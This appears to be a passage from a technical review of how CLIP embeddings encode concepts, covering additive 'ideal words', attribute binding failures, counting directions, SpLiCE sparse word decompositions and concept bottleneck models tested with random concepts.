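The experiments show that the chosen heads carry much of the signal that misleads CLIP, but the heads may do other things too. The small loss on ordinary pictures is partly a result of the selection, because Hufe and colleagues' procedure rejects any head whose inclusion would lower accuracy on ImageNet-100 too much. It would therefore exclude a head that was important for both reading and recognizing objects. Accuracy can also fall more on other tasks, as when ViT-L lost 1.7 points at telling aircraft models apart.

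The heads appear to respond to the look of script and may not recognize words. When the follow-up replaced real words with scrambled characters, the attribution score ranked the heads of ViT-B/16 almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98) and those of ViT-H/14 similarly (0.79). In ViT-B/16, even a blank border in place of the text predicted fairly well which heads mattered, so some of them probably respond to borders in general. In ViT-H/14, shapes without text gave much poorer predictions.

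Some information about written words also reaches the embedding by other routes. After Hufe and colleagues removed the heads, the models could still identify 25% to 54% of the words in IIIT5K when choosing from the short lists. Their edit changes only what the heads add to the class token, so information about the words remains in the patch tokens, which most multimodal language models use.

Suppressing heads throughout the image encoder has so far improved those models only slightly. Liu and colleagues set the selected heads' outputs to zero for all tokens and asked the models questions about pictures with misleading text. Average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points in Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 models and by at most 0.2 in InternVL3.5. In the follow-up, removing an equal number of random heads from the same layers of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 worked just as well on the easy and medium questions.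 Removing the selected heads worked better only on the hardest questions, with 46.9% correct against 46.0%.

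## How concept vectors add up, and what the sum loses

Heads, neurons and patches all contribute to a single embedding, so it has to represent every concept in the picture. The simplest way to combine concepts is to add their vectors. The embedding of "a red bike" would then be close to a vector that all such phrases share, plus one vector for "red" and one for "bike". *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) works out when such a sum is exact and tests it on the text embeddings of OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

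### Ideal words

Let $u_{(a,o)}$ be the embedding of a phrase that combines attribute $a$ with object $o$. The embeddings are decomposable if, for every combination on a list,

$$u_{(a,o)} = u_0 + u_a + u_o$$

Real embeddings satisfy this only approximately. The closest decomposable set, measured by total squared error, comes from simple averages. The common vector $u_0$ is the mean of all the embeddings, and the vector for an attribute is the mean over all $n$ objects it combines with, minus $u_0$:

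$$u_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{o} u_{(a,o)} - u_0$$

The vector for an object is the average embedding of the phrases that pair it with each attribute, minus the mean embedding of all the phrases. The vector for an attribute is calculated the same way, by averaging over objects. Trager and colleagues call these vectors ideal words. In an invented example with two colors and two objects, the mean of the four phrase embeddings is (2, 1). The two red phrases average (4, 1), and subtracting the mean gives (2, 0) for "red". In the same way, "blue" is (−2, 0), "bike" is (0, 2) and "house" is (0, −2).

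| Phrase | Embedding | Sum of ideal words | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a red bike" | (4, 3.4) | (4, 3) | (0, 0.4) |
| "a blue bike" | (0, 2.6) | (0, 3) | (0, −0.4) |
| "a red house" | (4, −1.4) | (4, −1) | (0, −0.4) |
| "a blue house" | (0, −0.6) | (0, −1) | (0, 0.4) |

The leftover depends on the combination and can't be assigned to the color or the object alone.

The color vectors sum to zero, so the ideal word for "red" represents red compared with the other colors on the list, and is not the embedding of the word "red" itself. Averaging also removes meanings that arise in only one combination, such as the greenhouse that "a green house" can suggest. Trager and colleagues computed ideal words from five colors and four objects and passed the sum for "green" and "house" to Stable Diffusion, which drew houses that were green.

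### When the sum is exact

Under CLIP's loss, the probability of a phrase with embedding $u$ together with an image with embedding $v$ is proportional to $e^{u\cdot v}$, with the temperature absorbed into the vectors. For a decomposable phrase embedding, this becomes a product:

$$e^{u_{(a,o)}\cdot v} = e^{u_0\cdot v}\; e^{u_a\cdot v}\; e^{u_o\cdot v}$$

If each text embedding is exactly the sum of an attribute vector and an object vector, the probability of an attribute-object pair given an image has one factor that involves only the attribute and the image, and another that involves only the object and the image. The attribute and the object are then independent given the image. Conversely, if the probabilities factor this way for every image, their logarithms are sums, and the text embeddings must be sums too, provided the image embeddings span the whole space.

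A photograph of a red bike in front of a blue house shows how strict this condition is. A model that described the picture correctly would divide the probability equally between "a red bike" and "a blue house". "Red" and "bike" would then each have probability 1/2, and independence would give "a red bike" only 1/4. If $s$ is the dot product of a phrase with the image, exact addition forces

$$s(\text{red bike}) + s(\text{blue house}) = s(\text{blue bike}) + s(\text{red house})$$

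so the two correct phrases can't both score higher than the two wrong ones.

For pictures of a single object, a weaker condition is enough. If the most likely color is the same whichever object the phrase names, and the most likely object is the same whichever color it names, then replacing the embeddings with sums of ideal words doesn't change the top prediction.

Trager and colleagues tested the approximation on MIT-States, whose labels pair an attribute with an object, and on UT Zappos, a set of shoe pictures. Ideal words reduce the number of vectors needed for MIT-States from 28,175 to 360. The "real words" rows use the embeddings of separate phrases for the attribute and the object.

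| Dataset and text vectors | Pair correct | Attribute correct | Object correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States, full phrases | 7.7% | 16.2% | 47.8% |
| MIT-States, real words | 10.0% | 19.3% | 49.3% |
| MIT-States, ideal words | 11.5% | 21.4% | 50.8% |
| UT Zappos, full phrases | 12.4% | 17.1% | 55.7% |
| UT Zappos, real words | 8.4% | 10.3% | 51.0% |
| UT Zappos, ideal words | 10.8% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

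Ideal words beat real words throughout. On MIT-States they also beat the full phrases, so at least some of what the sum discards there did not help classification.

Averaging can also remove an unwanted attribute. On the Waterbirds dataset, Trager and colleagues combined each bird label with each background and averaged over the backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.3% to 64.6%, although a more elaborate projection method reached 68.8%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the task is to recognize hair color regardless of gender, averaging raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 83.9%, compared with 76.1% for the projection method. Average accuracy fell by two points.

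Differences between image embeddings can also be added to text embeddings. To search for one particular shirt, Trager and colleagues averaged the embeddings of five pictures of it, subtracted the average for all shirts, and added the result to the embedding of a sentence about a shirt. This scored 37.0 on mean reciprocal rank, where 100 means the right picture always comes first. A method that trains a new word for each item scored 28.4. Without the subtraction, the score fell to 22.1.

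### Do pictures add up too?

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, tested addition with collages. They placed one picture in the top left quarter of a blank image and another in the bottom right quarter, then looked for the weights that best rebuild the collage's embedding from the two originals:

$$z_{ab} \approx w_a z_a + w_b z_b$$

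For ImageNet pictures, the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, and the rebuilt vector had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the real one. For pairs of captions joined end to end, the weights were 0.59 and 0.47, and the cosine similarity was 0.88. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that a joint embedding is roughly the average of its parts' embeddings.

The baseline for the 0.76 is above zero, because all image embeddings share a large common part and even unrelated pictures have positive cosine similarity. The reported averages allow a rough estimate of this baseline. If the embeddings have length 1 and the weights are a least-squares fit, the two original pictures had a cosine of about 0.34 with each other. An unrelated third picture, equally similar to both, would get weights of about 0.25 and a cosine of 0.41 with their weighted sum. The collage's 0.76 is well above that, so its embedding does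 contain something of both pictures. But its weights, near one half, are lower than perfect addition would give. CLIP scales embeddings to length 1, so a collage embedding that pointed exactly along the sum would have weights of about 0.61.

*Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) averaged the embeddings of all pictures with red objects to get the vector for "red", and did the same for other concepts. Its linear model predicted combinations such as "red sphere" from the scores for the separate concepts, with a mean average precision of up to 0.971, which further supports the idea that concept vectors add up. But a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere would also score high on both "red" and "sphere", so the result depends on how often such scenes occur.

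Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) tested this more directly in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* They estimated a vector for each object by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain it, then approximated the embeddings of two-object scenes by adding the vectors for their two objects. The table shows the share of embedding variance explained for a set of rendered scenes and for matching texts. The part that all embeddings share doesn't inflate this measure. The object and concept vectors here depend on the object's position in the scene.

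| Encoder | Scenes from whole objects | Scenes from separate concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, text | 92% | 84% |
| Untrained network, text | 69% | 56% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, images | 84% | 71% |
| Untrained network, images | 53% | 34% |

Much of the additive structure is present before any training, but it is clearly stronger in trained CLIP. Uselis and colleagues also used this structure to edit the embeddings of scenes from CLEVR, a set of rendered images of simple colored shapes. When they subtracted one object's vector from a scene's embedding and added another's, the result retrieved the intended scene almost every time.

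### Why a sum loses the pairing

If an embedding were a pure sum of concept vectors, a scene with a red cube and a blue ball would have the embedding

$$u_0 + u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{cube}} + u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{ball}}$$

A scene with a blue cube and a red ball has the same terms in its sum as one with a red cube and a blue ball, so their embeddings would be identical and no later comparison could tell them apart. Recording which property belongs to which object is called binding, and a model that can't do it treats a caption as a bag of words.

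An additive scheme could keep track of which attribute goes with which object in two ways. The vectors could depend on position, so that "red on the left" differs from "red on the right", or the leftovers could carry the pairing. In the example with bikes and houses, adding the ideal words gives (4, 2) for both pairings if $u_0$ is counted once for each object. Because of the leftovers, adding the full phrase embeddings instead gives (4, 2.8) for a red bike and a blue house, but (4, 1.2) for a blue bike and a red house.

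Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, tested binding with rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders. CLIP chose one of five labels for each picture. In scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a yellow sphere, the correct label might be "red cube", and the wrong ones included "red sphere" and "yellow cube". A third test asked about spatial relations, such as "cube behind sphere". The columns cover three separate sets of combinations, and the numbers are for CLIP without further training.

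| Test | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 94.2% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Two objects | 27.0% | 7.2% | 31.4% |
| Spatial relation | 26.8% | 15.0% | 0.0% |

A model that recognized the colors and shapes but paired them at random would be right about a third of the time in the two-object test. CLIP's errors fit this pattern, since it got both the color and the shape wrong in only 1.5% of its mistakes on the third set. Its score of zero for spatial relations is worse than guessing. That set contains only one arrangement, a cylinder in front of a cube, so a fixed preference for certain phrases could explain the score.

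Fine-tuning on the first set of two-object scenes raised accuracy on that set to 87% but lowered accuracy on the third set to 0.25%. The model had learned particular combinations of colors and shapes rather than a general way to pair them.

### Present in each encoder, lost in the comparison

These failures could mean that the embeddings don't record which attribute belongs to which object, or that images and texts record it differently. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, distinguished between these explanations by testing each encoder alone. For each object, such as a cube, they trained a linear classifier to predict its attribute from the embedding of a two-object scene. The test scenes used attribute-object pairs absent from the training data. They also asked CLIP to choose between the true caption and one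 with the attributes swapped, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Dataset | Attribute from image embedding | Attribute from text embedding | True or swapped caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 96% | 100% | 58% |
| PUG:SPAR | 99% | 99% | 53% |
| PUG:SPARE | 95% | 100% | 50% |

Each encoder therefore records the pairing in these simple scenes, but comparing an image with a text hardly uses it. Koishigarina and colleagues put chance level for the CLEVR classifiers at 12%, because there are eight colors. A fairer baseline is 50%, since a bag of words would still narrow the choice to the two colors present. As a control, they trained encoders to recognize attributes without linking them to objects. Classifiers on those embeddings reached 66% for images and 85% for texts, so the control embeddings also retained some pairing information.

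The result also holds, though less strongly, in scenes with many objects, where accuracy stayed above 80% for texts but fell to about 60% for images. In another test, a linear classifier had to detect one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. It was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while comparing the image with captions did no better than guessing.

Uselis and colleagues traced this information to what remains of an image embedding after subtracting the vectors for the separate concepts. New classifiers identified the concepts from this remainder only 5% of the time, down from 94%, but still identified whole objects 85% of the time, down from 96%. Subtracting the object vectors reduced both accuracies to 2% or less.

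If the two encoders record the pairing in different directions, a linear map might align them. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a matrix $A$ that changes only the text embeddings, so that the score becomes

$$f(\text{image})\cdot A\,g(\text{text})$$

CLIP stayed frozen. The training data included captions with swapped attributes, and the matrix was trained to move their embeddings away from the image's embedding. Accuracy at choosing the true caption rose to 95% on CLEVR, 97% on PUG:SPAR and 94% on PUG:SPARE. On real photographs, the same correction applied to a ViT-B/32 did about as well as NegCLIP, a version of CLIP whose encoders were fine-tuned with shuffled captions.

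| Benchmark | CLIP | Linear correction | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| ARO, relations | 63% | 82% | 81% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 62% | 74% | 75% |
| COCO, right match ranked first | 30% | 41% | 41% |

The gains on ARO are weaker evidence because, as Lewis and colleagues point out, a model can answer some of its questions without the picture. The correction also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying single objects. In the synthetic tests, the matrix, unlike the classifiers, was not tested on new combinations.

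Uselis and colleagues locate CLIP's real weakness in new combinations of concepts. They trained small networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its colors and shapes, then tested them on scenes containing only unseen combinations. The predicted embeddings usually contained the right concepts, with accuracy above 80% once training covered more than 30% of the combinations. But for whole objects, accuracy with CLIP's image embeddings never exceeded 20%. CLIP seems to have a separate code for each combination and no simple rule for building it. If the image and text encoders each learned their own codes, nothing would make them agree on combinations that are rare in training.

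The scene also affects how much of the pairing survives. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a representation reduces the uncertainty about which objects are present, once the lists of colors and shapes are known. The main test used pictures of 18 objects drawn from 64 combinations. DINOv2's class token resolved 42% of this remaining uncertainty, and its patch tokens resolved 94%. Linear classifiers recovered less than 1% from the class token, while classifiers that multiply pairs of coordinates recovered 38%.

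For CLIP's ViT-L/14, Huang and colleagues combined the class token with the average of the patch tokens. Together, these resolved 48% of the uncertainty in scenes with up to seven colors and seven shapes, and 56% when the picture size was increased from 224 to 336 pixels. On CLEVR, they resolved 68% at the smaller size. The claim that CLIP's image encoder contains the pairing is therefore well supported for two objects but only partly true of crowded scenes.

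### Can any shared space do better?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the failure is built into the geometry. They list four things that a space of length-1 vectors compared by cosine similarity should represent: basic content, attribute binding, spatial relations and negation. They claim to prove that no such space can satisfy the first together with any of the others. For binding, the argument runs as follows:

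1. A picture of two objects should be similar to each object and dissimilar to all others. The best position for its embedding is then along the sum of the two object embeddings, assuming that the embeddings of all objects roughly cancel out.
2. An attribute should change an object's embedding only slightly, and towards the text embedding of the attribute. A red car is thus the car vector plus a small multiple of "red".
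3. If "red" and "black" are equally close to cars and balls, the multiples are the same for both objects. A red car with a black ball and a black car with a red ball then have the same sum.

If "not a dog" must be as dissimilar as possible to "a dog", its vector must be the exact opposite. But reversing two vectors leaves their cosine similarity unchanged, since $(-x)\cdot(-y) = x\cdot y$, so "not a dog" and "not a cat" would be only as similar as "a dog" and "a cat". Kang and colleagues require the two negations to be more similar than that, because both apply to almost everything else.

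The binding argument is weakest in its first step. The listed conditions require only that some similarities be greater than others, but the proof puts every embedding at the best possible position. An embedding slightly away from that position would still meet the conditions, so adding a small, distinct vector for each pairing would separate the two scenes and leave the basic content intact. Kang and colleagues argue that their result survives random disturbances, but a consistent vector for each pairing isn't random.

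The experiments also count against a strict reading of Kang and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning or re-projecting CLIP's embeddings can't give the space the missing properties. The linear correction to the text side restores most of the binding in two-object scenes. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes of up to two objects, described as sequences of tokens. Each encoder still output one vector, and cosine similarity was used to compare them. With 400 possible objects, the encoders accurately identified unseen objects after training on about half of the 400. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share seen in training rose from 30% to 40%. Encoders that took pixels as input behaved similarly.

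The successful encoders appear to multiply concept vectors as well as add them. Suppose that on one coordinate "red" is 2, "blue" is 1, "cube" is 3 and "ball" is 1. Adding all four gives 7 both for a red cube with a blue ball and for a blue cube with a red ball. Multiplying within each object and then adding gives 2·3 + 1·1 = 7 for the first pair but 1·3 + 2·1 = 5 for the second. Among about 500 trained models, those whose embeddings best fitted a formula with such products were also the best at recognizing unseen objects. The best-fitting formula multiplied the concepts of both objects together. When applied to CLIP, it predicted concepts well but whole objects hardly at all.

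Kang and colleagues' remedy is to compare every word token with every image patch, instead of using a single vector for the text and another for the image, and to score the resulting grid of similarities with a small convolutional network. With ViT-B/16, this raised accuracy from 63% to 96% on a test of object colors and from 31% to 64% on one of spatial relations. On a CLEVR binding test where guessing gives 25%, accuracy rose from 20% to only 40%. The method uses information that the finished embedding may lack, but it is slower than comparing two stored vectors.

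### Is there a direction for "three"?

Counting provides a different test of the additive account. If CLIP has a counting direction, the step from two to three should be the same vector whatever is being counted. The counting head and the direction labelled "two of something" in ViT-L/14 suggest that such a direction exists, but their labels don't show that it is the same for different kinds of image.

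Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (*Do vision models know that three is three?*, 2026) tested this in 46 vision encoders with pictures of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and rendered spheres. Within each kind of picture, they matched images of two with the most similar images of three and subtracted one embedding from the other. The table shows, for a CLIP model, the average cosine similarity between these differences and the average step from two to three. Rows show the kind of picture the average step came from, and columns show the kind it was tested on.

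| Step taken from | Dots | Fingers | Digits | Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Fingers | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Digits | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Spheres | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

The high values on the diagonal are weak evidence of a direction for number, because the step for digits may just be the difference between the shapes "2" and "3". The other values are better evidence. All of them are significantly higher than for random pairs of pictures, but they average only 0.19. They are low partly because of noise in the individual pairs, which lowers the diagonal values too. Dividing by the diagonal values to correct for this noise gives a cosine of roughly 0.35 between the steps for fingers and spheres. CLIP thus seems to have a weak common direction for this step, along with larger components specific to each kind of picture.

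SigLIP's steps agree better, averaging 0.31 across kinds, with a high of 0.54 between dots and spheres. Three dots or spheres usually cover more of the picture than two, so area could explain some of that agreement. Across all 46 encoders, 47% of the comparisons between kinds were distinguishable from random pairs, compared with 99% for the step from "dog" to "horse" across photographs, sketches and other styles. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest this is because an animal keeps its shape across styles, whereas three fingers and the digit 3 share no such visual cue.

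## Describing an embedding as a short list of words

If an image embedding is roughly a sum of concept vectors, one should be able to recover the concepts from it. Bhalla and colleagues do this with SpLiCE (Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings), which rebuilds an image embedding from the text embeddings of a few words. Unlike methods that label heads or neurons, SpLiCE needs only the finished embedding, so it works with any CLIP model.

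### How SpLiCE finds the words

The words come from the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of web images. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out unsafe captions and took the most frequent words and two-word phrases. They dropped entries whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another entry's embedding, and phrases whose embeddings were that similar to the average of their two words' embeddings. This left a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 5,000 phrases.

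SpLiCE then subtracts the average image embedding from the picture's embedding and the average vocabulary embedding from each word's, because images and texts otherwise lie in separate regions. It scales all the results back to length 1. If $z$ is the centered image embedding, the columns of $C$ are the centered word embeddings and $w$ holds one weight per word, the ideal list solves

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\|w\|_0 \quad\text{subject to}\quad z\cdot\frac{Cw}{\|Cw\|}\ge 1-\epsilon$$

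Here $\|w\|_0$ is the number of words with a nonzero weight, so the problem asks for the shortest list that comes within $\epsilon$ of the original direction. Finding the exact answer would mean searching through an enormous number of word combinations. SpLiCE solves an easier problem, known as the Lasso, which penalizes the sum of the weights:

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\|Cw-z\|^2+2\lambda\sum_j w_j$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter list. The penalty also shrinks the weights of the words that stay, so SpLiCE rescales $Cw$ to length 1. It then adds the average image embedding back and rescales again.

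In an invented example, the picture of a dog on a beach has the centered embedding (0.8, 0.6), and the vocabulary has three words.

| Word | Embedding | Dot product with the picture | Weight, $\lambda=0.1$ | Weight, $\lambda=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| "beach" | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "cat" | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |

With $\lambda=0.1$, the two chosen words rebuild the embedding as (0.7, 0.5), leaving a remainder of (0.1, 0.1). A word joins the list only if leaving it off would make its dot product with the remainder exceed $\lambda$. For "cat", that dot product is 0.02, so it stays off the list. Although "cat" resembles the picture, "dog" already covers what "cat" and the picture share. With $\lambda=0.7$, only "dog" is left, and the cosine similarity between the rebuilt embedding and the original falls from almost 1 to 0.8.

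The result depends on what else is in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary also included the phrase "dog beach" at (0.8, 0.6), that phrase would get a weight of 0.9 and both single words would get a weight of zero.

Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because "minus tiger" doesn't name anything. A negative weight can't be read as the word's antonym either, since CLIP doesn't place antonyms in opposite directions. The average cosine similarity after centering was 0.14 across 71 pairs of antonyms, and 0.61 between words and the same words preceded by "not". Allowing negative weights brought the rebuilt embeddings slightly closer to the originals but made the listed words match human captions less well.

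### When such a list exists

Bhalla and colleagues give four conditions that are together sufficient for a short list of concepts to rebuild an embedding exactly:

1. Each picture or text contains only a few concepts.
2. CLIP encodes these concepts and ignores everything else, such as lighting, camera angle or the choice between synonyms.
3. The embedding is linear in the concepts.
4. A picture and a text with the same concepts have the same embedding.

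The second and third conditions make the image embedding a weighted sum of concept vectors, and the first keeps the sum short. The fourth lets text embeddings replace the image's own concept vectors. The formal proof also uses a fifth condition, that the embedding of a single word is the vector for its concept. This is doubtful for a word like "boxer", which can mean a dog or an athlete.

Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that the conditions hold exactly. The fourth fails for unprocessed embeddings, which is why SpLiCE subtracts the means. The third holds only roughly, as the test with collages showed. SpLiCE's lists are evidence against the second, because they include "macro shot" for a close-up and "blackandwhite bw" for a black-and-white picture. CLIP therefore encodes some properties of the photograph as well as its subject.

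### Why accuracy survives when similarity doesn't

Bhalla and colleagues recommend lists of about 10 to 30 words, partly because earlier research found that people understand explanations best with fewer than 32 concepts. The table gives zero-shot accuracy for an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, with the original embeddings and with embeddings rebuilt from 20 to 35 words.

| Dataset | Original embedding | Rebuilt from words |
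|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 96% | 96% |
| SUN397 | 67% | 66% |
| Caltech-101 | 90% | 86% |
| VOC 2007 | 92% | 83% |

The loss can be much larger on ImageNet. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) report that accuracy drops from 61.9% to 42.9% with SpLiCE. SpLiCE recovers the original ImageNet accuracy with 512 words per picture, but we can learn little about the words from this, because the embedding itself has only 512 dimensions.

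Although accuracy often holds up, the rebuilt embeddings have a low cosine similarity with the originals. Bhalla and colleagues found that using words often gave no higher similarity than using 15,000 random vectors, though words gave much higher accuracy. They attribute this to non-semantic "noise" that CLIP also encodes, which words can't describe and classification doesn't need. The remainder could instead contain real content that the vocabulary misses.

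High accuracy can't settle this. If $\hat z$ is the rebuilt embedding, $r$ the remainder and $t_k$ the text embedding of class $k$, then the class score is

$$t_k\cdot z = t_k\cdot\hat z + t_k\cdot r$$

Dropping the remainder $r$ changes the prediction only if $t_k\cdot r$ differs enough between classes. For example, a remainder that represented a dog's collar would be meaningful but would have no effect on a choice between "dog" and "cat".

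The original vocabulary missed some real content. Many ImageNet classes are species or breeds that one or two common words can't describe, and adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably. But rarer words seem to make up only a small part of the remainder, since doubling a vocabulary from 5,000 to 10,000 single words improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 without improving cosine similarity.

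Retrieval is a harder test because captions describe more than an object's category. On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, Peirone and colleagues found that a correct caption ranked first for 67.2% of pictures with the original embeddings and 36.4% with SpLiCE's. On COCO the figures were 51.9% and 32.3%. Bhalla and colleagues found that a dictionary learned from images, and not restricted to words, was slightly better than the vocabulary at finding pictures from captions once the lists had more than 30 entries.

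So the remainder must carry some meaning, probably including relations and pairings, which adding more single words would not recover. How much of the remainder is meaningless is still unknown.

### What the lists show about datasets

Averaging the weights over many pictures summarizes a dataset without labels. Bhalla and colleagues compared the classes "man" and "woman" in CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs. "Bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten strongest concepts for women. The only clothing words in the top 50 for men were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The researchers then looked at the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 in the "woman" class showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

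The lists for ImageNet's monarch butterflies often included "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the validation pictures contained purple flowers. For kimonos, the seventh most common concept was "doll", although every picture showed a real person. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the "doll" result to a bias in CLIP or its training captions. A word on a list can therefore describe either the pictures or CLIP's associations with them, and the only way to know which is to look at the pictures.

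The weights also followed changes in a dataset of cars from 1991 to 2012. In years when convertibles or yellow cars were more common, the weights of "convertible" and "yellow" were generally higher. This is good evidence for those two words because the true proportions were known.

Setting a word's weight to zero is a simple way to edit an embedding. On celebrity portraits, removing "glasses" and "eyewear" lowered zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at recognizing gender fell only from 97% to 96%. On Waterbirds, removing words such as "bamboo" and "forest" from a trained classifier raised its accuracy on waterbirds in front of land from 48% to 60%. The Waterbirds table doesn't show the effect of removing random words, so part of that gain may not depend on what the words mean.

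In a user study, people rated SpLiCE's words as more relevant to the picture and more informative than those of two earlier methods. They saw only twenty pictures, all of which the model had classified correctly, so the study gives little evidence of how useful the lists are when CLIP is wrong.

### Would random words do as well?

Several studies have tested whether high accuracy after passing an embedding through a list of words is evidence that the words are the right ones. They did this by replacing the words with nonsense.

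In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined a method that improves zero-shot classification with descriptions from the language model GPT-3. The method compares the picture with several phrases such as "waffle, which has a round shape", rather than with "waffle" alone, and averages the similarities. Their alternative, WaffleCLIP, replaces these descriptions with random words ("foot loud") or random characters. The table gives average accuracy on eight datasets for ViT-B/32.

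| Added to the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% |
| GPT-3 descriptions of the class | 58.6% |
| Random words and characters | 58.6% |
| GPT-3 descriptions of another class | 55.0% |
| A general category, such as "food" | 59.0% |
| Category, random text and GPT-3 descriptions | 60.2% |

Most of the gain from GPT-3 thus seems to come from averaging over several phrasings. But the meaning of the descriptions still affects CLIP, since descriptions of the wrong class reduced accuracy below that of the class name alone. Meaning also helps when it resolves an ambiguity. For example, "breed" makes clear that a boxer is a dog. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024) argued in response that well-chosen descriptions do help. It selected them using feedback from CLIP's embedding space and found a benefit even in tests without the class name, where averaging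 over variants of that name can't explain the gain.

WaffleCLIP keeps the class name in every phrase, so it never relies on the random words alone. A concept bottleneck model, by contrast, scores a picture on a list of concepts, and a trained classifier predicts the class only from those scores. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) got more than 85% accuracy on ImageNet-100 with random strings as the concepts, and again with terms from Roman law.

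The reason is simple algebra. If a matrix $W_c$ turns the embedding $f(x)$ into concept scores and another matrix $W_f$ turns the scores into class scores, then

$$W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x)$$

which is an ordinary linear classifier on the embedding. With enough concepts, training can reach almost any $W$, whatever the concepts are. When Tapli and colleagues put a nonlinear step into the part that computes the concept scores, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

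*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that scores along random directions can determine an embedding exactly. If the embeddings vary along $m$ directions, scores along $m$ or more random directions give enough equations to solve for the embedding, so a classifier can use the scores regardless of what they are supposed to mean. On CIFAR-100, models with meaningful concepts did only marginally better than models with the same number of random ones.

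They also tested concepts directly, on drawings with a known shape, color and texture. They replaced the trained classifier with the correct rule, which labels a picture a red striped square if it scores as red, striped and square. Accuracy fell from 100% to 21% with concepts learned from unrelated pictures, and from 100% to 4% with concept labels from an object detector, where guessing gives about 3%. The trained classifiers had compensated for badly wrong concept scores.

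A short list doesn't guarantee meaningful words either. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaces every concept name in an existing model with random text and shows pictures that the model still classifies correctly from one or two "concepts". The training procedure had assigned each concept to particular classes before labelling the pictures, so even a meaningless name could indicate the class.

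This objection is weaker against SpLiCE's zero-shot results, because that test trains no classifier. It compares the rebuilt embedding directly with the embeddings of the class names, and random vectors did much worse. But the vocabulary probably contains many of the class names, or words close to them, so good accuracy on common objects may show only that the list includes the object's name, not that its other 20 words are right. Checks against the pictures, like the count of swimwear photographs, are better evidence for the individual words.

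### Preserving the distances between images

SpLiCE fits each picture's embedding separately, matching it as closely as possible. Peirone and colleagues argue that text embeddings are poorly suited to such close matching because their geometry differs from that of image embeddings. Their method, GRACE, learns one procedure for all pictures and is designed mainly to preserve the similarities between them.

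GRACE starts with the cosine similarity $\alpha_{ij}$ between image $i$ and word $j$. Synonyms all score high on this measure, so a small network $\mathcal{H}$ looks at the image embedding and gives each word a number between 0 and 1 that can turn its score down. The result is the calibrated evidence:

$$\tilde\alpha_i = \alpha_i\odot\mathcal{H}(z_i)$$

A softmax turns these scores into positive weights $w_i$ that sum to 1. The rebuilt embedding is

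$$\tilde z_i = w_i^{\top} C\,Q$$

where the rows of $C$ are now the word embeddings and $Q$ is a learned orthogonal matrix. Such a matrix can rotate or reflect the words as a group but can't change the angles between them, so "dog" stays as close to "puppy" as before.

The training loss has two main parts. The isometry term compares all pairwise cosine similarities in a batch before and after rebuilding:

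$$\|\tilde Z\tilde Z^{\top}-ZZ^{\top}\|_F^2$$

The rows of $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ are the original and rebuilt embeddings, scaled to length 1. The isometry term can be zero even when the rebuilt embeddings point in different directions from the originals. For example, if two images have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), GRACE could rebuild them as (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). The cosine similarity between the two images is 0.6 both before and after, so the isometry term is zero, but each rebuilt vector is perpendicular to its original. A contrastive term prevents this by pulling each rebuilt embedding towards its own original and away from the others. Two further terms favor short lists and similar lists for pictures of the same category. The second of these uses category labels, which SpLiCE doesn't need.

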